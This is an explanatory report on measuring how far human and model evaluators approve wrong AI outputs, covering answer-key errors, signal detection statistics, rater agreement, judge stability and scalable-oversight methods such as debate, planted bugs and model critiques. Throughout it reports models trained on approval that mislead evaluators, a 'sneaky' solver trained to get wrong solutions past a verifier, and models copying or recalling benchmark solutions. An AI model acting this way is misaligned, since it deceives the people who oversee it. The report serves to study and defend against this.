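Mathematics benchmarks have errors too, including FrontierMath, a collection of problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave an error estimate of 7% at the benchmark's release, reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and used 10% as a cautious figure. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected set followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

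Some errors in problems have changed verdicts, though not every error does. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch regraded one problem in January 2026 because of a faulty grader and found that five model versions had solved it. Several models had also correctly answered a public problem as written, although its wording was wrong.

The error rate auditors find depends on how they choose items. *UGMathBench* (2025) checked 300 versions of undergraduate mathematics problems, all drawn from problems where OpenAI's o1-mini had failed at least one version. It found 19 bad versions, or 6%, but estimated that only about 2.7% of the whole benchmark was bad. Random sampling avoids this bias, but the rate can still be high. For *SALUS* (2026), reviewers checked a random 200 of the 1,534 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and found errors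 in 68 of them (34%). The maintainers' own update had left 47 of those 68 errors in place.

### Strict and lenient tests move the gap in opposite directions

A test that is too strict fails correct work. Measured correctness falls, the gap between approval and correctness appears larger, and raters who rightly accept the work look fooled. A test that is too lenient passes faulty work. Measured correctness rises, the gap appears smaller, and raters who rightly reject the work look too harsh. In either case,

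measured gap = true gap + share right but failed − share wrong but passed

where both shares are out of all answers. This holds whether or not the raters' mistakes are independent of the key's. The table applies it to the trained model in the example, which is right 80% of the time.

| Answer key | Measured correctness | Gap | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% | −6 points | 10% | 10% |
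| Fails 10% of right answers | 72% | +2 points | 33% | 10% |
| Passes 10% of wrong answers | 82% | −8 points | 10% | 12% |
| Does both | 74% | 0 points | 35% | 12% |

When mistakes in the answer key make raters look fooled when they weren't, nearly all of the effect comes from marking correct answers wrong. With open-ended answers, this mistake is also more likely than marking wrong answers correct, because a wrong answer seldom happens to match a wrong key.

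Audits that re-examine only the tasks a model failed find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. The filter for SWE-bench Pro looked at every task. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem engineers cited most often was tests that check too little, and the agent review cited this problem in 4.1%. Some errors therefore make the measured gap smaller, but we can't calculate the net effect from counts of flawed tasks.

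A solution that fails a flawed test can still be wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review 31 solutions that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Its *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the tests had rejected valid work on only 1 of the 27 tasks involved. This is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, partly because a solution can be bad even when the task's tests are unfair. The maintainers also looked for code they would accept into the project, which is a higher standard than working code, and 27 tasks is a small sample.

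### When passing the tests is not enough

Passing tests may show that code works, but not that anyone would want to use it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

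Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. One still got the core functionality wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each passing solution, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. The estimates are rough, and the reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers.

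In METR's 2026 study, four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being told who or what had written each one. They could accept the code or request changes. The solutions came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Scores based on maintainers' decisions averaged 24 points below the test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. The adjustment works only if maintainers are as inconsistent about AI code as about human code. They may also have recognized some of the human solutions.

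These results don't show that the tests were wrong 24% of the time, because some maintainers objected that the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and such code can be correct. Others found that the code didn't solve the problem or that it broke something else, which the tests had missed. A researcher measuring the gap has to decide which objections count. If "right" means that the code works, objections to style don't belong in the key. If it means that a project could use the code, tests alone are a very lenient key.

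An answer key that checks only the final result also passes answers that a model recalled or copied rather than worked out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from a later release of the software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis stopped using SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes).

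In an experiment on synthetic math problems, Puduppully found that 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems had invalid reasoning behind them. If an evaluator read the reasoning and rejected all of these answers, a key based only on final answers would give the evaluator a false-negative rate of at least 31.6% on those problems, even though the reasoning was in fact invalid.

### What researchers can do, and what it costs

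One remedy is to have experts re-check the answers where the raters and the key disagree. In the example after training, there are 180 such answers, 90 that raters accepted but the key marks wrong and 90 that raters rejected but the key marks correct. If the experts judge all 180 correctly, the measured false-positive rate falls from 35% to 8.7%, close to the true 10%.

It is slightly too low because nobody re-checks the other 820 answers, and the raters and the key are both wrong about 10 of them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for medical tests, describes re-checking only the disagreements as typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. If raters share many of the key's mistakes, the bias could be large. Experimenters can estimate it by also re-checking a random sample of the agreements, but most of those checks will find no mistakes.

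Experimenters need to check disagreements in both directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models on statistics exams, re-checked the key only where at most one model had agreed with it. This caught two errors among 73 multiple-choice questions, but it would have missed any wrong answer in the key that two or more models had matched. The experts also shouldn't know which version of the model wrote an answer, or they may be more lenient towards one version.

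Expert time is the main expense in auditing an answer key. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks required at least 828 individual reviews, and its audit of the 286 flagged tasks required 1,430. AI agents can do some of this work more cheaply, but an agent built on a model similar to the judge may miss the same errors.

Another remedy is to make several answer keys independently. If two sources judge every answer, there are four possible combinations of verdicts. Their shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, which are two error rates for each source and the share of answers that are truly right. With three sources, such as the raters and two separate keys, there are seven of each, so researchers can estimate all the error rates without a perfect key. *Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification*,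 a genetics paper, uses this approach and notes that it depends on an assumption of independence that nobody can check. That assumption is risky for AI benchmarks, since two sets of tests based on the same vague description will probably share mistakes. Writing another key also repeats what is often the most expensive part of making a benchmark.

The cheapest remedy is to report how the result changes under different assumptions about the key. Habibzadeh (2022), in *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test*, shows that researchers can recover a test's true error rates if they know those of the reference. For a key that is wrong at random at rate k, the correction is

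true false-positive rate = (share accepted but failed by the key − k × approval) / (share failed by the key − k)

with each share again out of all answers. Someone who saw only the measured figures from the example could then report the following:

| Assumed key error rate | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0% | 34.6% | +16.6 points |
| 2% | 16.7% | 31.3% | +14.7 points |
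| 5% | 14.4% | 25.2% | +10.8 points |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| 12% | 7.9% | 0.9% | −7.0 points |

If the answer key's error rate is above about 12%, the corrected rate after training is negative, which is impossible, so either the key has fewer errors than that or its errors aren't independent. The range in the table is too wide to show whether the raters changed, and only an audit of randomly chosen items could narrow it. A developer's estimate of the error rate may not help much, as the revisions to FrontierMath show.

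Mistakes in the key distort the main experiments on approval training fairly little, because accuracy barely changed in them. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Even if the key were wrong on 10% of items, the corrected figures would be about 64% and 91%. The correction is small because most answers were wrong, so right answers that the key marks wrong are a small share of all those it marks wrong. Key errors have a larger effect in Zhou's run with reasoning allowed, where accuracy was 84% and the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. A key error rate of 5% would lower that 54% to about 36%.

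Wen and colleagues' reading task has a further safeguard. Its false-positive rates cover the same chosen options before and after training, so any right answer that the key marks wrong counts equally in both. The programming task is less protected, because the trained model could have written a working program where the starting model hadn't, and an overly strict test would fail both programs. A human study of Chandna and colleagues' repaired run would be more exposed to such errors than either task if it compared all the answers that each version got wrong, because accuracy in that run rose from 49% to 72%.

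## How can a real change in evaluators' accuracy be told from noise?

Even with a perfect answer key, a measured false-positive rate depends on which people judged which answers, how long they had, whether the experimenters counted "unsure" as a rejection, and chance. If the rate really has risen, raters may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may have become more willing to accept any answer.

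### Worse discrimination or greater willingness to accept

In the invented case with 200 answers before training and 200 after, raters accepted more right answers and more wrong answers after training, so both explanations could be partly true.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates them. It assumes that every answer gives the rater an impression of how right it is, and that the rater accepts when the impression is strong enough. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the distance from the midpoint between them to the rater's threshold for accepting, and a negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which for this purpose are

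d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 0.65 |
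| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | −0.71 |

Raters became more willing to accept answers (the criterion) and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones (sensitivity). If only the criterion had changed, they would now accept 90% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones. If only sensitivity had fallen, they would accept 73% and 49%. So the change in criterion explains about 16 points of the 25-point rise in false positives, and the loss of sensitivity explains about 9.

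A shift in c could mean that raters lowered their standards, or that their standards stayed the same and training made every answer look better. In a blind study, raters see both models' answers mixed together without knowing which model wrote each one. They can't easily apply a different standard to each model, so the shift probably comes from the answers.

In Zhou's main experiment, the judge accepted more wrong answers after training but no more right ones, so its sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.4 to 0.4.

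The pattern differs when the answers stay fixed and only the text around them changes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 model judges 180 questions about images, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Adding a plausible explanation raised the judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 points and of right answers by about 11 points. The criterion moved by about −0.4 on average, with no clear change in average d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the change. Generic text that didn't address the question made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, which suggests that the explanations' content mattered, not just their presence.

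These calculations assume that evaluators' impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that graded ratings can test this assumption but yes-or-no verdicts can't, because each boundary between ratings acts as another threshold. Wen and colleagues collected five levels of confidence, which give four thresholds. Their payments distorted the confidence levels that evaluators reported, but the test requires only that the order of the levels be meaningful.

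Sensitivity (d′) is also harder to estimate precisely than a false-positive rate. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers at each stage, and independent verdicts, the 25-point rise in the false-positive rate has a 95% interval of 12 to 38 points. The interval for the 0.44 fall in d′ runs from a fall of 0.99 to a rise of 0.10, which includes no change. A study would need about 300 right and 300 wrong answers at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

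Computing d′ separately for each rater creates another problem, because z is infinite if a rater accepts, say, all five wrong answers they see. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) examined two common corrections, one of which adds 0.5 to every count. That correction turns 5 out of 5 into 92% but 50 out of 50 into 99%, so a rater's corrected d′ depends partly on how many answers they judged.

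### How many wrong answers does a study need?

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting a change that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none. For a false-positive rate that goes from p₁ to p₂, and independent verdicts, the number of wrong answers needed from each version of the model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

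where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% and 80% targets. Detecting a rise from 30% to 48%, roughly the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task, takes about 111 wrong answers per version. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370, because n grows with the inverse square of the difference.

These are counts of wrong answers, and a good model produces few. If the model is right 80% of the time, it takes about 555 questions to get 111 wrong answers. The programming task had about 100 wrong programs per version, which gives roughly 77% power to detect a rise as large as the one observed, if the verdicts were independent.

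Verdicts from the same person usually aren't. A lenient rater accepts more than average every time, so the tenth verdict from that rater adds less information than a first verdict from someone new. Survey researchers measure the loss with the *design effect*, which *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines as the variance of an estimate from a clustered sample divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. For m verdicts per rater it is

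design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation between verdicts by the same rater

With 11 verdicts each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.5, so the study needs about 167 wrong answers per version instead of 111.

| Rise in false-positive rate | Independent verdicts | 11 per rater, correlation 0.05 | 11 per rater, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 65% | 59 | 88 | 176 |
| 30% to 48% | 111 | 167 | 334 |
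| 30% to 40% | 353 | 530 | 1,060 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 2,060 | 4,120 |

The loss can be much larger. *The story vs the storyteller*, a study of how persuasive people found video clips of patients, planned for 1,152 ratings. Assuming correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, it counted those ratings as only 67 to 92 independent ones.

The full correction applies when different people judge the two versions. If each rater judges both, as in Wen and colleagues' study, a lenient rater raises both rates, so the leniency cancels out when the rates are compared. The remaining variation between raters comes from differences in how strongly training affects their judgments.

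### Ten programmers and p = 0.049

Wen and colleagues' paired t-test accounts for this variation by treating each evaluator as one observation and comparing the average change in error rate with the spread of changes across people. For the ten programmers, p = 0.049, so the 95% interval for the average change barely excludes zero. If the average change was close to the 14.4-point rise in the overall error rate, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 29 points.

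The direction of the change has somewhat better support than its size. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors after training. If each programmer's error count were equally likely to rise or fall, at least nine of the ten counts would change in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

The questions are a sample too. Suppose all ten programmers had judged the same 20 programs, and training happened to leave two of them with bugs nobody could see. Everyone would make the same extra mistakes, so the ten changes in accuracy would be very similar and the t-test would return a tiny p-value. A different 20 programs might show no effect, and hiring more programmers to judge the first 20 wouldn't reveal that. Wen and colleagues' design is less vulnerable to this problem because they assigned problems at random and nobody judged the same problem twice. Chance differences in which problems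 each evaluator got therefore add to the spread between evaluators, which the t-test can take into account.

A mixed-effects model handles both samples at once. For wrong answers, it could take the form

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + effect of training + rater's leniency + question's difficulty

with the last two terms drawn from bell curves whose widths the model estimates. *DEPART* (2026) describes models of this kind as standard in psycholinguistics. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) uses one with separate terms for cases and raters to analyze ratings of diabetes advice.

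The statistical model should also let the effect of training differ between raters and between questions. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated grading, found that simpler models, in which only the baseline varies, can give overly optimistic conclusions. Ten raters are too few to estimate such variation well. Zhou's Gemma experiment showed that adding raters or questions cannot replace adding training runs.

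### How the conditions of a study change the verdicts

A short time limit gives raters less evidence and should lower d′ for both versions of the model. If training makes answers longer or harder to follow, the limit lowers d′ more after training and causes part of the rise in errors. Having raters judge both versions under two different limits would show how much of the rise comes from the limit. A short limit can still be realistic, since Wen and colleagues note that public voters may spend only about a minute on an evaluation.

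Pay and instructions mostly affect the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Similarly, a rater who loses $6 for accepting a wrong answer and $2 for rejecting a right one should accept only when at least 75% sure the answer is right.

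Wen and colleagues' payments were the same for right and wrong answers, so they didn't directly favor acceptance over rejection. But they discouraged raters from answering "unsure", which counted as a rejection, and so probably raised acceptance for both versions of the model. A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive to exaggerate because raters expect to earn the most by reporting what they actually believe. For example, a rater could earn $9 × (1 − e²), where e is the distance between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). A rater with no idea whether a program works can then expect $6.75 for saying 50% and $4.50 for claiming certainty.

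Training evaluators can improve their d′. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a session on spotting AI-generated images raised analysts' d′ by 0.36, with no significant shift in their criterion. An approval study should therefore finish training its evaluators before counting their verdicts, then mix the two versions' answers in random order so that practice and fatigue affect both equally.

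Removing weak raters changes whom the results describe. It can also be unreliable, because a practice round like Wen and colleagues' ten items is a noisy test. With a hypothetical cutoff of seven correct answers, 17% of people who only guess would pass and 22% of people who are right three-quarters of the time would fail. Removing raters after the main experiment could favor one version of the model if the experimenters have seen the verdicts, but removing them beforehand can't.

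When a study forces raters to answer yes or no, guesses by undecided raters count as real acceptances and rejections. An "unsure" option avoids this, but the experimenters must then decide how to count those verdicts. Suppose 20% of verdicts on wrong answers are "unsure" before training and 10% after, with the other 10% now "75% confident" that the answer is correct. The false-positive rate rises by 10 points if "unsure" counts as rejection and not at all if it counts as acceptance. Reporting both versions would show whether a result depends on this choice.

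Asking raters to pick the better of two answers, one right and one wrong, removes the criterion. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the raters in the invented case would pick the right answer 78% of the time before training and 68% after. An approval rate can't be calculated from these choices, because the raters don't accept or reject individual answers.

Comparing false-positive rates only on questions that the model fails both before and after training keeps a change in the mix of errors from being mistaken for a change in evaluators' accuracy. For example, a model might give 100 wrong answers, 50 with obvious mistakes that raters accept 10% of the time and 50 with subtle ones that they accept 50% of the time. The false-positive rate is 30%. If training corrects 40 of the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, the rate among the remaining 60 wrong answers is 43%, although no answer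 has become more convincing. On the questions that the model fails both times, the rate is 43% before and after. However, this method leaves a smaller sample of harder questions and misses errors that training introduced on questions the model used to get right.

### How closely do human raters agree?

Recent studies of AI outputs report anything from near-perfect to poor agreement between raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 AI responses and found an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) collected 10 to 15 ratings for each of 600 AI-written sentences per task and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for sentiment but 0.68 for toxicity. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three trained doctoral students rated AI health advice with chance-corrected agreement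 between 0.63 and 0.78.

Agreement is lower where the ratings call for more interpretation. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55 for individual ratings, so about half the variation came from real differences between responses. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated AI analyses of financial reports, and the ratings varied more between experts than between analyses. The statistics in these studies aren't directly comparable, but agreement varies too much across studies for a new one to reuse another's figure.

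Some disagreement between evaluators comes from differences in threshold rather than ability. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in the 1940s, radiologists' conflicting readings of the same X-rays seemed mysterious until researchers traced part of the disagreement to response bias. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because raters can all be misled by the same convincing error.

Averaging several raters' judgments reduces the effect of random disagreement, but taking a majority vote also changes the quantity being measured. If each rater independently accepts 40% of wrong answers before training and 65% after, a majority of three accepts 35% before and 72% after. The measured rise is then 37 points instead of 25, even though the individual judgments are the same.

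### How steady are model judges?

A model judge can give different verdicts on identical input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness. The average flip rate was 6.4%. The judge's verdicts varied on 20% of prompts, but the overall winner was the same in all ten runs.

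Changing the instructions has a larger effect. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 as a judge on 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. One set dropped the request for reasoning and several other instructions. With that set, the share of prompts whose outcomes changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in reruns with unchanged instructions. The aggregate score fell by only 4.09 points because most of the changes canceled out.

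Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdicts somewhat, even when the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself on identical prompts. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the loss for ratings from 1 to 5 was roughly three times the next largest. Repeating the same prompt can't detect this problem. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a judge can become more stable under repetition while becoming less stable under rewording.

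Instructions can also move the threshold directly. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one flipped 32% to 70.5% of four judges' verdicts, and at least 99% of the flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges were following their instructions, as they should, but the flips mean that a judge's false-positive rate depends on both the model and its prompt.

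Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar shift in 60 judge designs that checked answers against a reference. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%, while the share of errors that were false positives fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a detailed one. With about 21 errors per 600 answers, false positives fell from roughly 17 to 11. This practical effect is small, but it would be larger for judges that make many errors. The researchers derived most of their answer key from the judges' own consensus, which probably makes the judges look more accurate than they are.

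In a comparison before and after training, random flips in a judge's verdicts mainly add noise. Changing the prompt, threshold or judge version between the two measurements is worse, because it can produce a shift that looks exactly like an effect of training.

### What a sound report contains

The most useful thing a study can publish is every verdict, with an identifier for the rater, the question, the model version and the training run. Readers can then calculate all four counts, fit their own model and see whether a few people or questions drive the result. Alongside the verdicts, a report should give:

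- the false-positive and false-negative rates, d′ and c for each version of the model, with intervals that allow for repeated raters and questions
- the smallest change the study could reliably detect, fixed before the verdicts came in, so that a null result has a clear meaning
- the full confidence ratings, and the results under each way of counting "unsure"
- the time limit, the payments, the instructions, and how many raters the team removed, when and by what rule
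- the false-positive rate both on all wrong answers and on questions that every version failed
- for a model judge, its exact version, prompt and threshold, its flip rate on identical input, and the results with at least one reworded prompt
- the result of each training run separately

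## How can the gap be measured where there is no answer key?

A legal brief, a slide deck or a patient's care plan has no reference answer to check it against. To measure the gap on such work, researchers need a standard more reliable than an ordinary rater's verdict. They can use the judgment of someone who knows more, errors they planted themselves, criticisms that direct raters to possible flaws, or a slower second reading.

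### Checking lay verdicts against experts

In the simplest design, lay people and experts judge the same outputs, and the gap is lay approval minus expert approval. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) develops a version called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. The non-experts are like people supervising a model that knows more than they do, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

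To show that suitable tasks exist, Bowman and colleagues had people answer four-choice questions with access to a 52-billion-parameter chat model. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, or from QuALITY with a five-minute limit. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
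| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model helped participants, but it also made them more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the team combined the participants' answers, 84 of the 100 MMLU questions reached the highest possible confidence, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Nobody could have identified these errors without an answer key or an expert. The sample was tiny, with four people per task after the team removed one from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors can't do.

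*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same protocol to tasks that have no answer key. Users without software expertise steer a model, and experts assess how closely the output matches what the users intended.

### Hiding the evidence from the judge

Researchers can also create experts by giving some participants information that the judges lack. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question without reading the story. Advisers had read it and could show the judge short, verified quotations. In a *consultancy*, one adviser defended an answer assigned at random, so half the advisers argued for the wrong one. In a *debate*, two advisers defended opposite answers. With human advisers, many of them university debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates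 and 74% after consultancies.

A consultancy works much like an approval study, because the judge accepts or rejects one adviser's answer. If exactly half the advisers defended the right answer, we can calculate error rates and a gap from the published accuracies.

| Adviser | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | about 12% | +14 points |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 26% | −6.5 points |

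Judges trusted the human advisers too much and GPT-4 too little. Michael and colleagues explain that GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, which helped judges spot them. The figures are rough because each row has fewer than 100 sessions, but they suggest that an adviser's skill at arguing can change the gap by about 20 points while the share of right answers stays at 50%.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as advisers and varied how persuasive they were. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. The team then used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and had a model that couldn't see the story the questions were about select the most convincing of several arguments. Stronger selection made the judge more accurate with two opposing advisers but less accurate with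 one, because arguments for wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than arguments for right ones when there was only one adviser.

In the single-adviser result, optimizing for approval again misled the evaluator. The debate result is encouraging, but it depends on a tool that marks quotations as verified. Khan and colleagues expect that without the tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. In both studies the expert's only advantage was access to a text, whereas a doctor or an engineer also has skills and knowledge that quotations can't convey.

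### Experts grading professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these attempts to grade work that has no answer key. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared work by models with work by a human professional, without labels showing which was which, and each comparison took over an hour.

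Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if every comparison had one right verdict and the experts made mistakes independently, each would be right about 82% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy could be lower.

The experts' preferences also mix correctness with presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall among the models of the time, winning or tying against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, so ranking the models by expert preference didn't put the most accurate one first. To measure the gap on these tasks, experts would have to record errors separately from their overall preference, and lay graders would have to judge the same work. Even then, the grading might not be fully blind, because some models have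 a recognizable style.

An hour of expert time per comparison is expensive, so others have automated the grading. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaces GDPval's experts with a small Gemini model. In a consistency check, three judge models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of verdicts, but this doesn't show that they agree with experts. OpenAI's automated grader matched its experts on 66% of comparisons.

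### Planting errors

Researchers can plant errors in the outputs and count how many the evaluators find, so they don't need an expert verdict on every output. They can also use this count to estimate how many errors the model made. If evaluators find 60% of the planted errors and 30 of the model's own, the model probably made about 50, provided that both kinds are equally easy to find.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used planted bugs to test CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They were also asked to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program,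 but ChatGPT and CriticGPT each caught substantially more of the planted bugs.

Knowing the bug made the scoring more consistent. Contractors agreed with each other much more on whether a review mentioned a particular bug than on other qualities, such as whether the review was comprehensive.

The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe than a comparison set of natural bugs from ChatGPT's training data. But that set contained only bugs that a rater had caught, whereas training on approval discourages the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss.

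Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, which raters catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 30% of the time. If training removes every error that raters would have caught, 5 obvious and 35 subtle errors remain. If raters still catch each type at the same rate, they now catch 15 of these 40. A researcher who plants errors resembling the original mixture finds that raters catch 60% of them, and so estimates that the model still makes 15 / 0.6 = 25 errors, when it actually makes 40. The researcher would also estimate that raters miss 40% of the model's errors, when they miss 62.5%.

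McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs differ from natural ones and suggest training models to insert more realistic errors. One way to do this is to train a "sneaky" solver to get wrong solutions past a verifier, as Kirchner and colleagues did. Evaluators can also adapt to the test. CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on planted bugs, learned not to report many kinds of error that were less common among those bugs. The test also needs some programs without planted bugs, or an evaluator who complains about everything will score very well.

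*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. Some of the errors were models' own mistakes. Models inserted others at the researchers' request, and people then reviewed them. Experimenters can use the annotations to check whether a judge rejected a flawed solution for the right reason or was right by luck. In Wen and colleagues' cinema-ticket example, people rejected a faulty program because they expected a crash that doesn't happen. Scoring only the yes-or-no verdict would count that as a success, but the same suspicion would lead them to reject a correct program with similar-looking code.

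### Showing evaluators a list of criticisms

Another approach gives evaluators more help without changing what they evaluate. If many of them withdraw their approval after reading criticisms of the output, they probably missed something at first.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared labelers who looked for flaws in summaries unaided with labelers who also saw eight criticisms written by a model. Each summary answered a question about a text. Unaided labelers found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. Labelers who saw the criticisms found a flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. If a summary with no reported flaw counts as approved, approval fell from 46% to 22%, which suggests that the unaided approval rate was too high by at least 24 percentage points.

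That conclusion holds only if the criticisms were right, and labelers might have accepted false ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write deliberately misleading summaries and note the intended flaw. Labelers found that flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% with help. The writers judged about the same share of the reported flaws valid in both conditions (73% and 71%), so the help didn't noticeably lower the labelers' standards. But labelers with help still missed more than half of the intended flaws, so their verdicts can't reliably stand in for an answer key. Most of the extra flaws they reported were minor, and a summary with a minor omission may still be good enough.

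McAleese and colleagues tried something similar on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". CriticGPT reviewed many of these answers, and contractors rechecked those in which it flagged a problem. In 24% of these cases, they said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without criticisms, they reported a problem that serious in only 6%. The 18-point difference mixes two effects, since CriticGPT both picked out suspicious answers and showed contractors what to look for.

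Criticism can also fail to improve verdicts. The same team gave contractors pairs of programs for hard competition problems. One program in each pair passed the tests and the other failed, and the contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Criticisms from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly.

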